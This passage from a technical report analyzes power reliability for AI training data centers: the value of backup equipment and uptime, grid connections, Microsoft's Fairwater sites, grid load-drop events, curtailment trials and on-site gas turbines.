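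A second distribution path may save more money by avoiding shutdowns for planned maintenance than by preventing outages from faults. If a site with only one path had to shut down for two days a year to service the switchgear, it would lose $11.5 million of computing, about a third of the second path's cost. An Uptime Institute roundtable warned that sites below Tier III could lose weeks. At two weeks, the loss would be $81 million, and the second path would clearly pay for itself. Operators can reduce this loss without a full second path by servicing one building at a time, if the training job can continue on the others.

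Industry advice usually favors backup equipment more strongly. Willkie (2025), a law firm, calls on-site backup key to avoiding unexpected outages and keeping a data center running all day, but notes its high initial cost. That advice suits a data center whose customers need it constantly. For training, a reliable grid connection can replace much of the equipment, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives this reason for leaving it out of a site in Atlanta.

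### The value of a nine on a solar-powered site

Newkirk and colleagues asked the same question about sites that generate their own power. They modeled a site that trains models around the clock for 25 years on 100,000 H100s, in eight-GPU servers that each draw 7.3 kW on average and 8.5 kW at most. At 4,317 locations across the continental United States, they compared four ways to power it: a grid connection, a gas plant with diesel backup, and two versions of a solar farm with batteries, one distributing alternating current and the other direct current. The gas and solar sites are islanded, meaning they have no grid connection. For the solar sites, they simulated each hour of the year using local weather and searched for the cheapest combination of panels and batteries that carries the full load for a required share of the hours.

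They estimate that going from 90% to 99% uptime is worth about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A GPU, with its share of the server and cooling, uses roughly 1 kWh in an hour, and that hour of computing is worth $2.40. Running for an additional 9% of hours is therefore worth a little over $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9% more hours, worth about $0.02 per kilowatt-hour, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $0.002.

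Newkirk and colleagues then compared these values with the cost of the extra panels and batteries in each US climate zone. Raising uptime from 90% to 99% was worth the cost everywhere except Seattle. Raising it to 99.9% or higher was not worth the cost at any location, counting only the value of computing. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, for example, power for the direct-current solar site costs $0.27 per kilowatt-hour at 99% uptime, and going to 99.9% would be worthwhile only if it raised that cost by less than about 8%.

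The last hours are expensive because the batteries have to carry the site through the longest cloudy spell of the year. A site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive nearly the same sunlight over a year, but power costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and $0.61 at the California one, where the worst five days are much darker. The model sizes each site for a typical year, which leaves out the worst weather. Repeating the calculation for each year from 2010 to 2023 raised the average cost by 4.5% at the median site. Meeting a 99.9% target in real weather would probably cost more than modeled.

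This result applies only to islanded solar sites. A gas plant that can carry the full load all year already has most of the capacity needed for high uptime, and in the model its cost per kilowatt-hour falls as it runs for more hours. A grid connection may deliver 99.9% uptime at no extra charge. The solar result concerns cloudy weeks and the generator calculation concerns diesel engines, but in both, another nine of uptime stops being worth its cost at roughly the same point, because each nine has the same value in both cases and is worth much less than the one before.

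An hour lost at a solar site may also do less harm than an hour lost to a sudden fault, because operators can see a cloudy spell coming and watch the batteries run down. That gives them time to save a checkpoint, slow the chips or move work elsewhere. Newkirk and colleagues assumed a load that never adapts, so they regard their uptime figures as conservative.

### What it is worth to open sooner

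The main finding of Newkirk and colleagues concerns construction time. They charge a site the same $2.40 an hour for the computing its chips could have done there while it waited for power. They add this charge to the cost of building and running the power supply, then divide the total by the electricity the site uses over its life, discounting later costs and electricity at 7% a year.

Delaying a site's opening to wait for backup generators can lose far more money than the backup saves in a year. A year of 100,000 GPUs is worth $2.1 billion, so running at 99% availability loses $21 million a year, while opening a month late loses $175 million. Running at 99.9% instead of 99% would take more than nine years to make up for that month. Such delays are possible because equipment is scarce. *Annual outage analysis 2026*, an Uptime Institute report (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), describes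 a global shortage of generators, transformers, switchgear and UPS systems. Some owners have bought second-hand equipment or substitutes from suppliers with no record in data centers, and the institute believes that this contributed to several failures. If the building leaves room for the backup, an operator can open first and add it later.

In the model, solar sites take two years to build, gas plants about four, and grid connections between two and a half and five, depending on the state. At one site in southeastern Colorado, direct-current solar power costs $0.29 per kilowatt-hour and gas power $0.17, but adding the charge for lost computing raises these to $0.73 and $1.26. Nationwide, direct-current solar is the cheapest of the four options at 85% of locations and the grid at the other 15%. If gas plants took only three years, solar would still be cheapest at about 55% of locations, and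 gas at 35%.

This result depends on several assumptions. The charge makes sense only if the chips are available when the fastest site could open. If they arrive a year later, the first year's head start is worth nothing, and Newkirk and colleagues advise companies that know their delivery dates to use those instead. The model also holds the rental price at $2.40 per GPU-hour, although a chip's rent tends to fall as better chips come out. At the median location, the grid becomes the cheaper choice once a GPU-hour is worth less than $1.61. The waiting times for the grid come from power plant projects completed between 2018 and 2023, and a data center's wait may differ. The model leaves out the cost of grid upgrades that a large site may require, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

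Analysts disagree about solar in particular. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) concludes that a combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity, outperforms solar panels with batteries. It also notes that a data center operator who builds a power plant takes on the risk that it breaks down. The value of speed is better supported than the choice of solar. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, estimates that a grid connection in the US takes 36 to 84 months, while building the data center takes 12 to 24. It puts on-site power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, against $90 to $95 for grid alternatives. For a site that uses about 880,000 megawatt-hours a year, on-site power would add at most about $66 million a year, which is less than two weeks of rent on the site's GPUs.

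### What outages cost at ordinary data centers

The most often quoted figures for outage costs come from the Uptime Institute's surveys. Donnellan and colleagues report that in the 2025 annual survey, 57% of respondents put the cost of their most recent major outage above $100,000, and 20% put it above $1 million. More than 800 operators took the survey, but only 94 answered this question. Respondents estimated the total cost themselves, from the start of the outage to full recovery, including lost opportunities and damage to their reputation.

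At the rental price, a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose $100,000 in 25 minutes and $1 million in a little over four hours. Including the 1.5 hours of repeated work and reloading, the loss reaches $1 million in less than three hours, and even a one-minute outage costs more than $360,000.

The survey covers data centers that run banking systems, websites and corporate software, and Donnellan and colleagues say that very large AI training sites are not yet a focus of their report. They attribute the rising costs mainly to the growing number of services and businesses that depend on a single data center. An hour's outage at a small data center that handles payments can cost its customers far more than an hour's rent on the equipment. At a training site, nearly all of the immediate loss comes from idle equipment. The survey's averages therefore can't be used to work out the cost of a training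 outage, even after adjusting for size.

The surveys are more useful for estimating how much downtime equipment can prevent. Of 98 respondents who had a serious outage in the past three years, 87% said that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. UPS failures were the most common cause of major power-related outages, followed by transfer switches and generators. Some of those units may have failed when the grid did, in which case the site might have gone down without them too. But the break-even hours in the equipment table assume that backup always works, and an operator who expects it to work nine times out of ten should raise them by about a tenth. Better training and regular testing may be cheaper ways to avoid the same hours of downtime.

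### Training and inference

Donnellan and colleagues at Uptime are unsure how much redundancy training sites will settle on. They report that some large sites were built quickly, with relatively little resiliency, on designs like those of cryptocurrency mines, but that more recent evidence suggests a trend toward higher levels such as Tier III. They do not yet have good information on how often these sites fail or why. They say a major power or cooling failure could be expensive because of lost work, even if no customer notices it.

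They think inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, clearly needs high resiliency. An outage affects users immediately, as Grok's did in September 2026, and some of them will go to a competitor. The provider loses revenue from the missed requests and may owe its business customers compensation.

Each inference request needs only a small group of chips, so losing a rack affects few users, and another site can take over if it has a copy of the model and spare chips. A company with several inference sites can rely on them for redundancy and may not need to duplicate the equipment in each building, but a synchronous training job usually has no other site to move to.

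A trend toward Tier III seems at odds with the arithmetic above, which favors little backup for training on a good grid connection. One possible explanation is that owners plan for more than one use of the building. Epoch AI's cost model assumes a much shorter life for servers than for the facility, so a hall built for training in 2026 may hold a different generation of chips and serve customers a few years later. Adding a second power path to a working hall is much harder than building it in from the start. Owners may also want a building they can lease to any tenant. Donnellan and colleagues do not give the reasons, so both explanations are guesses.

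### Who bears the loss

The company that decides how much backup to install is often not the one that loses most when the power fails. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips at Abilene and OpenAI as their user, and Oracle does not operate the building. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* describes a site that the data center developer QTS built with Microsoft as the tenant. Microsoft owns the chips there, and OpenAI probably uses some of them. An outage at such a site can hurt the landlord, the chip owner and the model developer in different ways.

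The contracts between these companies are mostly confidential, but data center landlords commonly promise a certain availability of power and cooling, often in a service level agreement (SLA), and credit the tenant part of the rent if they miss the target. The lease usually excludes claims for lost profits, but it may allow the tenant to leave after repeated failures.

Rent credits cover very little of a training site's loss from an outage. If construction costs $10 million per megawatt, the landlord needs about $1.3 million per megawatt a year to recover it, using the same factor of 0.13. For the 100,000-GPU site, that is about $16,000 an hour, compared with $240,000 an hour in lost computing. After a 24-hour outage, a full refund of the day's rent would be less than $0.4 million, while the loss in computing, including repeated work and reloading, would be about $6.1 million.

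A landlord who owes only rent credits therefore has little financial reason to install generators, even where they would save the site as a whole more than they cost. A tenant who wants generators has to require them in the lease and pay for them through the rent. The tenant may also decide to do without them, which can be sensible for training on a good grid connection.

The chip owner and the developer that uses the chips split the cost of an outage in a similar way. If the developer pays only for the hours it receives, the chip owner loses income during the outage. If the developer owes a fixed payment, it pays for the idle hours unless the agreement provides for credits. In both cases the developer's model is delayed, and a credit for unused hours does not cover that delay. Insurance can cover part of such losses. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 resiliency survey, 18% of 348 organizations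 had insurance against outages at their cloud providers, a share that has risen gradually.

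## Supply from the grid

Leaving out generators and UPS units makes sense only where the grid rarely fails. How often a site loses grid power depends partly on its region and partly on the lines, substations and transformers that connect it to the transmission network.

### Lines, substations and spare transformers

The simplest connection is one line from a grid substation to the site's substation. If that line fails, the site has no grid power until a crew repairs it. Utilities often connect larger customers through a loop instead. They cut into an existing line between two grid substations and bring both ends to the site, so power can arrive from either direction. Circuit breakers on both sides of the site confine a fault to one half of the loop while the other half keeps supplying the site. Without those breakers, a fault anywhere on the line interrupts the supply.

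A site can also have two separate lines, either from the same grid substation or from different ones. Every arrangement leaves some failures uncovered:

| Connection | Failures that still cut off the site |
|---|---|
| One line | A fault on the line, or the loss of the grid substation behind it |
| Loop between two grid substations | Faults on both halves at once, or a fault in the site's own substation |
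| Two lines from one grid substation | The loss of that substation, or a storm that hits both lines on a shared route |
| Two lines from two grid substations, on separate routes | A fault in the site's own substation, or a blackout across the region |

A second line protects the whole site only if it can carry the full load alone. If a 300 MW site has two 200 MW lines, it has to shed 100 MW as soon as either one fails. The same site needs three 100 MW main transformers, and a fourth gives it N+1 redundancy. If the fourth is already connected, it can take over within minutes, but a stored unit can take weeks to move into place, fill with oil and test.

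*From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) argues that the power and data center industries should plan together. It notes that AI campuses place loads of hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts on a single substation. A fire or flood there would be a common-cause failure for every line that ends in it.

Grid planners call their version of redundancy N-1. They simulate the network with each line, transformer and large generator out of service in turn, and check that the rest can carry the load without overheating or voltage going outside its limits. N here means all equipment in service, whereas data center engineers use it for the minimum needed. The test protects the network but does not guarantee power to each customer. A grid can pass even if a site has a single point of failure, such as one supply line. Planners accept that the site will lose power when that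 line fails, provided the fault does not spread.

After a failure, a site with one spare transformer has none until the replacement arrives. A crew can usually repair an overhead line in hours or days, but manufacturers in 2025 were commonly quoting two to four years for a large transformer. If each of the four transformers in the example has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and one fails, the chance that another fails during a three-year wait for the replacement is about 9%. With a one-month wait, it would be about 0.25%. Operators who want to keep N+1 over the life of a site may therefore need a second spare, or to share a pool of spares with other companies.

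Rabobank estimated that a new grid connection in the US takes three to seven years. A second line on its own route can lengthen the wait because it needs its own land and permits. Bashir and colleagues put the planning horizon at five years for a data center company and more than ten for a utility. A campus of several gigawatts can also require upgrades far from the site, because lines overheat if they carry too much current.

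### Fairwater Atlanta

Microsoft relies on the grid more than most companies do. In November 2025 it announced Fairwater Atlanta, an AI site in Fayetteville, Georgia. Microsoft says it chose the location partly for its resilient utility power, which let it forgo on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution for the GPU fleet. Dual-corded distribution feeds each rack by two separate power paths, so the rack keeps running if one fails or is out for service.

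The GPUs at Microsoft's site depend on the grid, the site's own transformers and a single power path to each rack. Each rack draws about 140 kW and each row about 1,360 kW, so a row holds nine or ten racks. With up to 72 GPUs per rack, a fault that cut power to one row would take up to about 700 GPUs offline. Microsoft installed energy storage on the site, but says it is meant to even out the power swings of large jobs.

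Microsoft describes the site as "capable of achieving 4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99% availability, or 53 minutes of downtime a year, at the price of a less protected site. The company does not say where it measures availability. If the utility supply and the equipment between it and the racks each reach 99.99%, the racks have power 99.98% of the time, and yearly downtime doubles to 1.75 hours.

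The rough prices used earlier give an estimate of the saving. Epoch AI puts the site's computing load at 636 MW and its capital cost at $24.1 billion. At $4.0–4.5 million per megawatt, generators, UPS units and a second distribution path for that load would cost $2.5–2.9 billion, a little over a tenth of the total. Spread over the equipment's life, that is $330–370 million a year. Epoch AI estimates the site's computing capacity at 769,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $1.8 million an hour at the same rental price used earlier. The equipment would have to prevent about 180 to 200 idle hours a year to pay for itself.

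Microsoft's choice would therefore save money even if the supply reached only three nines instead of the claimed four, since the site would lose less than nine hours a year if the downtime came in one long outage. The case is weaker if there are many short interruptions. If each one loses 1.5 hours to repeated work and reloading, about 120 a year would justify the full set of equipment, and fewer would justify a UPS alone.

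### What still has backup at Atlanta

Microsoft's statement covers only "the GPU fleet". The company has not said whether it protects the storage that holds checkpoints, the network, the control systems, or the pumps and chillers. These loads are mostly small beside the GPUs, and it would be reasonable to protect them.

A state air permit shows that the campus as a whole was designed with generators. Lagunas (2024), a review for Georgia's Air Protection Branch, covers an application by QTS, which built the site, to add 28 emergency diesel generators to the 207 already permitted. The 235 generators were to serve seven buildings. All but six were rated at 2.25 or 2.5 MW, so together they could produce between 520 and 580 MW.

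That is less than the 636 MW that Epoch AI estimates for the computers in the four buildings it attributes to Microsoft, before any cooling. If the permitted capacity has not increased since, the generators could not power the whole campus, which is consistent with Microsoft's account. But the review dates from more than a year before the announcement and does not specify which loads the engines would serve or how many QTS later installed. Some of the engines may serve buildings that Microsoft does not rent. Epoch AI also notes two more buildings under construction and does not know whether Microsoft is their tenant.

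Microsoft does not leave generators out of every site. Its May 2026 slides about a site at Tyrone describe emergency backup generators that run for testing and maintenance, typically for much less than 24 hours a year, and otherwise only in rare grid emergencies and outages (Microsoft, 2026).

### Whether results bear out the claim

Microsoft appears to have published no measured availability figures for Atlanta since it made the claim, and no public record of outages there has surfaced. According to Epoch AI, the first two buildings began operating in October 2025 and the other two in June 2026, so only half of the site has been running for about a year.

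A year without an outage would support a claim of four nines but not prove it. Suppose that outages occur at random and last four hours each. A supply with three nines would then average about 2.2 outages a year and have an 11% chance of a year with none. With four nines the chance would be 80%, or about seven times as high. A single four-hour outage would use up more than four years' allowance at four nines, but it could still be bad luck.

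### Fairwater Wisconsin

The other Fairwater site is at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the Atlanta site as having the same architecture and design, so the two might have the same power arrangements.

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin appears to differ visibly in at least one way from what the company announced for Atlanta. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), a satellite image from September 2025 shows backup generators at the first building, which by then looked complete from above. The building began operating in April 2026 with an estimated 369 MW of computing load. Epoch AI expects a second building in early 2027 and a total of 2,263 MW in 2028.

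The images cannot show whether the generators back up the GPUs or only the cooling, storage and network, as may also be the case at Atlanta. Microsoft tied its decision at Atlanta to the grid supply there and has made no similar claim for Wisconsin. A design that is safe on one grid connection can be a poor choice on another, so Microsoft could well have kept more backup in Wisconsin, even with the same halls and chips.

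Cost estimates do not settle the matter. Epoch AI's figures are about $38 million per megawatt at both sites, but that is probably because Epoch AI estimates cost from computing capacity, in which case the figures would not reflect a saving on generators.

### When many data centers leave the grid at once

Data centers can also disrupt the grid. A short circuit on a transmission line lowers the voltage over a wide area until breakers disconnect the line, normally within a few hundredths of a second. Many data centers respond by switching to batteries and generators. If enough switch at once, the grid suddenly has far more generation than load.

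NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) traces a series of short circuits in the eastern United States on July 10, 2024, to a failed lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, on a 230 kV line. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so utilities set the breakers to close again automatically in case the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent, and the breakers at the two ends made three attempts each, partly at different times, resulting in six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

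The line's protection worked as intended, and no utility equipment disconnected any customer. About 1,500 MW of load nevertheless left the grid, all of it from data centers whose own controls had moved them to backup power. NERC found three patterns of behavior, depending on the equipment:

- A battery UPS carries the load during the dip and returns it to the grid once the voltage recovers, usually within moments.
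- A rotary UPS, which combines a flywheel with a diesel engine, starts the engine and keeps the load until someone transfers it back by hand.
- A counting scheme, which operators can add to a battery UPS, moves the load to backup after a set number of dips, typically three in one minute. It also stays there until staff reconnect it.

The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then dropped off the grid and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the utility's reclosing and the data centers' dip counters. An operator looking at either system alone would not have found the problem, because each was sensible by itself. A utility recloses to restore service quickly, and a data center that has had three dips in a minute has some reason to expect a fourth.

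A larger event followed two years later, on July 22, 2026, when a conductor on another 230 kV line, in Virginia, pulled out of its fitting. The apparent cause was overheating from badly tightened bolts, according to preliminary findings by the utility, Dominion Energy, that accompany *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 states, calls the event the largest of its kind in PJM's history.

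| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial failure | Lightning arrester on a 230 kV line | Conductor fitting on a 230 kV line |
| Load that moved to backup | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency (normal is 60 Hz) | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return of the load | Hours, for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

In the 2026 event, data centers disconnected from the grid in two waves. The first wave removed 2,970 MW of load, which left the surrounding lines lightly loaded and raised their voltage. The high voltage triggered protection systems at other data centers, which disconnected another 1,099 MW about a minute later. The two waves add up to more than the net fall of 3,800 MW, perhaps because some load had returned in between. Dominion also found that one data center fed current back into the faulted line three times, which can prolong a fault and endanger repair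 crews.

Neither event caused a blackout. In 2026 PJM lost nearly 4% of its load in about a minute, cut back generation and brought the imbalance within limits after nine minutes. The danger is that these events are getting larger. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but NERC points out that they have not historically prepared for losing this much load at once. Generators already running at their minimum cannot reduce output further, as Power Magazine notes. If frequency or voltage rises far enough, protection systems can disconnect power plants too, which could turn the excess of power into a shortage. Reconnecting the load also needs care, since 1,000 MW returning in one step is as abrupt as 1,000 MW leaving.

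Data center operators had little reason to notice the problem, because the computers keep running during a transfer to backup power and a training job may not lose a single step. But the grid could still supply these sites, and every needless transfer makes them rely on batteries and engines that sometimes fail. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centers were disconnecting too early. He compared them to wind and solar plants, whose electronics once had similarly sensitive settings. Ride-through requirements would make data centers stay connected through ordinary dips, and NERC expects to include minimum ride-through levels in a standard in 2027.

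### What a dip does to a site without a UPS

All six voltage dips in July 2024 lasted at least twice the 20 milliseconds that computer hardware tolerates at such low voltage. If a hall like Atlanta's had been near that power line, with no UPS or other storage between its GPUs and the grid, the GPUs would probably have shut down at the first dip.

The six dips lasted 341 milliseconds in total. They would hardly affect an availability figure, since a supply with nine nines of availability could be out for that long every ten years or so. A synchronous job would still lose about 1.5 hours, so an operator comparing locations needs the number and depth of voltage dips as well as the hours of outage.

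A second line does not help much either, because the voltage falls across the neighboring network, including on lines that are working normally. Both feeds of a well-connected site can therefore dip together, which makes this one of the clearest common-cause failures in a grid connection. The remedy is on-site equipment that can fill a gap of about a tenth of a second. This takes far less stored energy than carrying the load until a generator starts. A 636 MW load uses 64 megajoules in a tenth of a second, or about 18 kWh, which is less than a small electric car's battery holds, but the equipment has to deliver it at full power almost instantly.

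The energy storage at Microsoft's Atlanta site might keep the GPUs running through a voltage dip if it responds fast enough and has enough power, and capacitors in the racks' power supplies could help. Microsoft has not claimed that either does so. Without such protection, GPUs that shut down in a dip would interrupt the training job and suddenly remove load from the grid. A transfer to backup power would also remove that load, but it would keep the job running.

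### Connections that allow curtailment

A grid operator can also ask a site to use less power. Planners usually treat a data center as a firm load, meaning that the grid must be able to supply it in full at all times, including on the worst day of the year and with one grid element out of service. They hold capacity in reserve for this, and if there is not enough they build more, which can take years. A non-firm connection lets the operator curtail the site when the grid is under stress. The site can then connect sooner, because the existing network needs to carry its full load only on ordinary days.

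Accepting power cuts in order to open sooner can be very good for the site. Suppose the grid operator orders a 40% cut for ten hours on ten days a year, and computing falls by the same 40%. The site then loses the equivalent of 40 full hours a year. For 100,000 GPUs at the rental price used earlier, that is $9.6 million a year, while opening a month sooner is worth $175 million, or about 18 years of such losses. If the site had to shut down completely for those 100 hours, it would lose $24 million a year plus the cost of restarts, still much less than the value of opening several months sooner. This result depends on the agreement limiting the hours of cuts. Without a limit, the site could face many more hours of cuts in years when the grid is short of power.

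### How far and how fast an AI cluster can cut its power

The best published test of such cuts is small. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* reports a five-day trial in London on a 130 kW cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The cluster ran a changing mix of jobs, including fine-tuning of language models, training on text and images, and batch inference. National Grid, a British network company, and EPRI, a US power-industry research institute, sent it 22 requests modeled on real events, some with several minutes' notice and some with none. The control software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish.

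The software reduced power in two ways, by capping the power of individual GPUs and by pausing or delaying jobs of low priority. The results differed with the kind of request:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Surprise emergency, modeled on a lightning strike in 2019 | Power down about 30% within 40 seconds |
| Further rapid cuts | Power down 40% within about a minute |
| Long cuts | Power held 10–40% lower for 2 to 10 hours |

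The cluster met all of the more than 200 power targets, and high-priority jobs ran at almost full speed. This is a strong result for the control software, but 13 of the paper's 18 authors work for Emerald AI, which makes it. No independent group has yet repeated the result at a large site. Fairwater Atlanta's computing load is nearly 5,000 times that of the test cluster.

The type of work is probably a bigger obstacle than size. High-priority jobs kept their speed because lower-priority ones used less power. When a single synchronous job fills nearly every GPU at a site, there is little else to pause. The operator can cap the power of all the GPUs, which slows the whole job, or save a checkpoint and stop it. On Lablup's cluster a save took 18 to 32 seconds, so a request for a deep cut within 40 seconds would leave time for little more than one save. Capping is better for a modest cut because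 the job keeps running. Its speed may also fall by less than its power, since chips tend to use power less efficiently near their limit.

The same team also showed that inference can move between sites. They capped the GPUs of a 60 kW cluster in Virginia for three hours while a load balancer sent some of the cluster's requests to a similar one in Illinois. Users of the Virginia cluster waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. A provider with spare chips elsewhere can therefore accept curtailment at one site with little effect on customers.

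The speed of load cuts matters most where planners let a site connect on condition that it cuts its load as soon as a particular line or transformer fails. Overhead lines heat up over minutes, so the remaining ones can often tolerate an overload until the site cuts its load, even if that takes 40 seconds or a minute. Software that responds in tens of seconds cannot help with a voltage dip, which is over in less than a tenth of a second.

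## On-site power plants, batteries and backup generators

An islanded site, which has no grid connection, avoids the wait for a utility to connect it and the voltage dips that grid faults cause. But it gives up the main strength of a grid, which is that hundreds of power plants share the load, so the loss of one rarely cuts off a customer.

In July 2026 Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cited a count by the research firm Cleanview of 59 data centers, totaling about 90 GW, that plan to generate their own power. Only some of them would depend mainly on their own plants. Occam Edge, a firm that analyzes infrastructure risk, tracks 12 such projects with 10.6 GW of announced capacity. Jigar Shah, an energy investor, told Axios that he expects much of the announced off-grid capacity never to be built. A more optimistic forecast, that 27% of data centers will rely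 entirely on on-site generation by 2030, comes from a survey cited in the trade magazine POWER and produced by Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells for this purpose.

### Spare turbines

The number of spare turbines a site needs depends on the forced outage rate, roughly the chance that a unit has broken down when the operator needs it. Texas RE's *Resource Adequacy Detailed Analysis*, from the body that monitors reliability on the Texas grid, gives a 2025 rate of 6.7% for gas turbines in combined-cycle plants. Those turbines ran about 70% of the time, so they are a closer match for a training site's turbines than units that run only at peak demand.

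If turbines break down independently, the probability that exactly k out of n are out of service is

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where p is the forced outage rate. Suppose a site needs ten turbines and has one spare. All eleven work 46.6% of the time (0.933¹¹), and exactly one is out 36.8% of the time (11 × 0.067 × 0.933¹⁰). The site therefore has full power 83.5% of the time and falls short for the other 16.5%, or about 1,450 hours a year. With two spares, the chances of none, one or two being out are 43.5%, 37.5% and 14.8%, which leaves a shortfall 4.2% of the time.

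| Spare turbines | Share of the year short of full power | Hours a year | Share of the year's energy missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4,380 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 1,450 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 370 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 77 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 14 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.4 | 0.003% |

A site that always needs full power would need five spare turbines to reach 99.9% availability. A site that can slow its chips needs fewer, because with two spares it is short by just one turbine in about 85% of the hours when it is short of power. In those hours, capping every GPU would keep the job running on nine-tenths of the power. At the rental price used earlier, and assuming computing falls in proportion to power, the second spare would save a 100,000-GPU site about $32 million a year in lost computing and the third about $8 million.

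The result depends heavily on the outage rate. In the Texas category for stand-alone gas turbines and jet engines, which mostly run at peak demand, the rate was 12.1%. At that rate, the site would lack full power 39% of the time with one spare and 17% with two. Conventional power plants across North America had a weighted rate of 9.2% in 2025, according to NERC figures reported by the trade publication Utility Dive. New turbines with a full-time crew might do better than the fleet, although training loads can strain the machinery.

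Planned maintenance also uses up spares. Combined-cycle turbines in Texas spent 10.8% of 2025 either shut down for scheduled maintenance or running at reduced output because of it. At that rate, a plant with twelve turbines would have an average of 1.3 in maintenance, more than one of its two spares. Utilities do much of this work in mild seasons, when demand is low, but a training site draws about the same power all year. An operator could shorten the work, but adding about one turbine to the numbers in the table would still be prudent.

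Developers have to order spare gas turbines with the rest of the plant, because buying one after a breakdown is hardly possible. Newkirk and colleagues cite quoted waits of four to seven years for new turbines. Repairs are quicker, and a site has one fewer spare until they are done. Forced outages at conventional plants in Texas lasted 70 hours on average in 2025.

A spare also has to take over quickly. Eleven turbines that share the work of ten each run at 91% of their capacity. If one trips, the others have to reach 100% within seconds. If they respond too slowly, the frequency falls and protection systems may shut down the whole plant. Batteries can cover the shortfall. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) models a data center plant with gas turbines, fuel cells and batteries that served its full load after the loss of any single unit. This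 modeled result is encouraging, but it covers only one failure at a time. An eleven-turbine plant with the Texas outage rate would have two or more units out for a sixth of the year.

### The gas supply

The table assumes that turbines fail independently, but they usually burn gas from the same pipeline. If the gas stops, every turbine stops, including the spares. With five spares, breakdowns leave the site short of power for 2.4 hours a year. A single pipeline that fails for two days once every ten years adds an average of 4.8 hours a year, which a sixth spare would not reduce.

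A gas pipeline can rupture, or a compressor that moves gas through it can fail. Cold weather can also reduce gas production, as it did in February 2021, when wells and processing equipment froze in Texas and gas-fired power plants ran short of fuel. Some compressors run on grid electricity, so a blackout can stop the gas supply even to a site with no grid connection. When gas is scarce, the pipeline company may also cut deliveries to customers without a firm contract. Texas RE found that the generating capacity lost to gas curtailments rose significantly in 2025, mainly outside winter.

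A second pipeline helps if it has its own route and its own source of gas. Some turbines can switch to fuel oil, which the site can store in tanks. Diesel engines are another option, and Newkirk and colleagues include them in their model of an islanded gas site. The engines differ from the turbines in design and fuel, so few faults would stop both. However, in that model diesel and turbine power enter the building through the same main distribution path, so a fault there would cut off both.

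Getting a pipeline built can also be difficult. Axios reports that New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline meant to supply fuel cells at a planned 2.5 GW campus, and that the rejection could contribute to a delay of years.

### A day on diesel in Virginia

On July 16, 2026, a data center in Sterling, Virginia, lost its main power supply and ran on diesel generators for almost 24 hours. Axios describes the site as off-grid and reports that its gas turbines went offline. *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* (Williams, 2026) reports that the operator, Vantage Data Centers, confirmed a power failure and the use of the generators. The head of the state's environmental agency wrote that an emergency had taken the primary power source offline.

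None of them gives the cause. If the plant had several turbines and all of them stopped, a common-cause failure in the gas supply, controls or switchgear is a better guess than separate breakdowns on the same day, which are very unlikely. More turbines of the same kind would probably not have helped, but the diesel engines kept the site supplied.

One resident near the generators measured 60 decibels at his property line, above the county's nighttime limit of 55, and left his home because of the noise and fumes. Wildfire smoke had already made the area's air dangerous. The agency said it had no authority to stop the generators in an emergency, and a county supervisor said he would propose ways to regulate them. If such rules pass, sites that rely on running diesel generators for long periods could find it harder to do so.

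Axios presents the incident as one of several signs of trouble with off-grid power. It also mentions reports that the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, went offline for days because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Abilene is weaker evidence about islanded sites because it is not one. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the site's developer, Crusoe, built a 300 MW gas plant to supplement a limited utility supply and serves the first 1.2 GW of the campus from both.

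Christian Okoye, Occam Edge's founder, told Axios that power engineers worry about whether off-grid data centers will meet their reliability targets, and that investors have little information on the subject. Operators have published no availability figures that could settle the question. Donnellan and colleagues at the Uptime Institute also say the risks of large on-site plants are not yet clear, particularly when data center owners, rather than power companies, run them.

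One argument for on-site plants is that redundancy costs less there. Most backup generators sit idle nearly all year, while a spare turbine in a plant that runs constantly can share the load. Lawrence (2026), in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, adds that an owner can sell some of the spare capacity to the grid. This benefit does not apply to islanded sites, which have no grid connection.

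### From a grid failure to a running generator

At a site with conventional backup, the controls wait briefly after a power cut in case grid power returns, then start the generators. The UPS carries the load until the transfer switch has connected it to the generators, usually in steps.

A lithium iron phosphate UPS battery near the end of its life can supply power for around five minutes, while nickel manganese cobalt batteries in the same space can last seven to ten minutes or longer (Bizo 2026, *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks*). An engine that starts normally needs much less than five minutes. The remaining time is enough for a few more attempts if the first one fails, but rarely for a repair.

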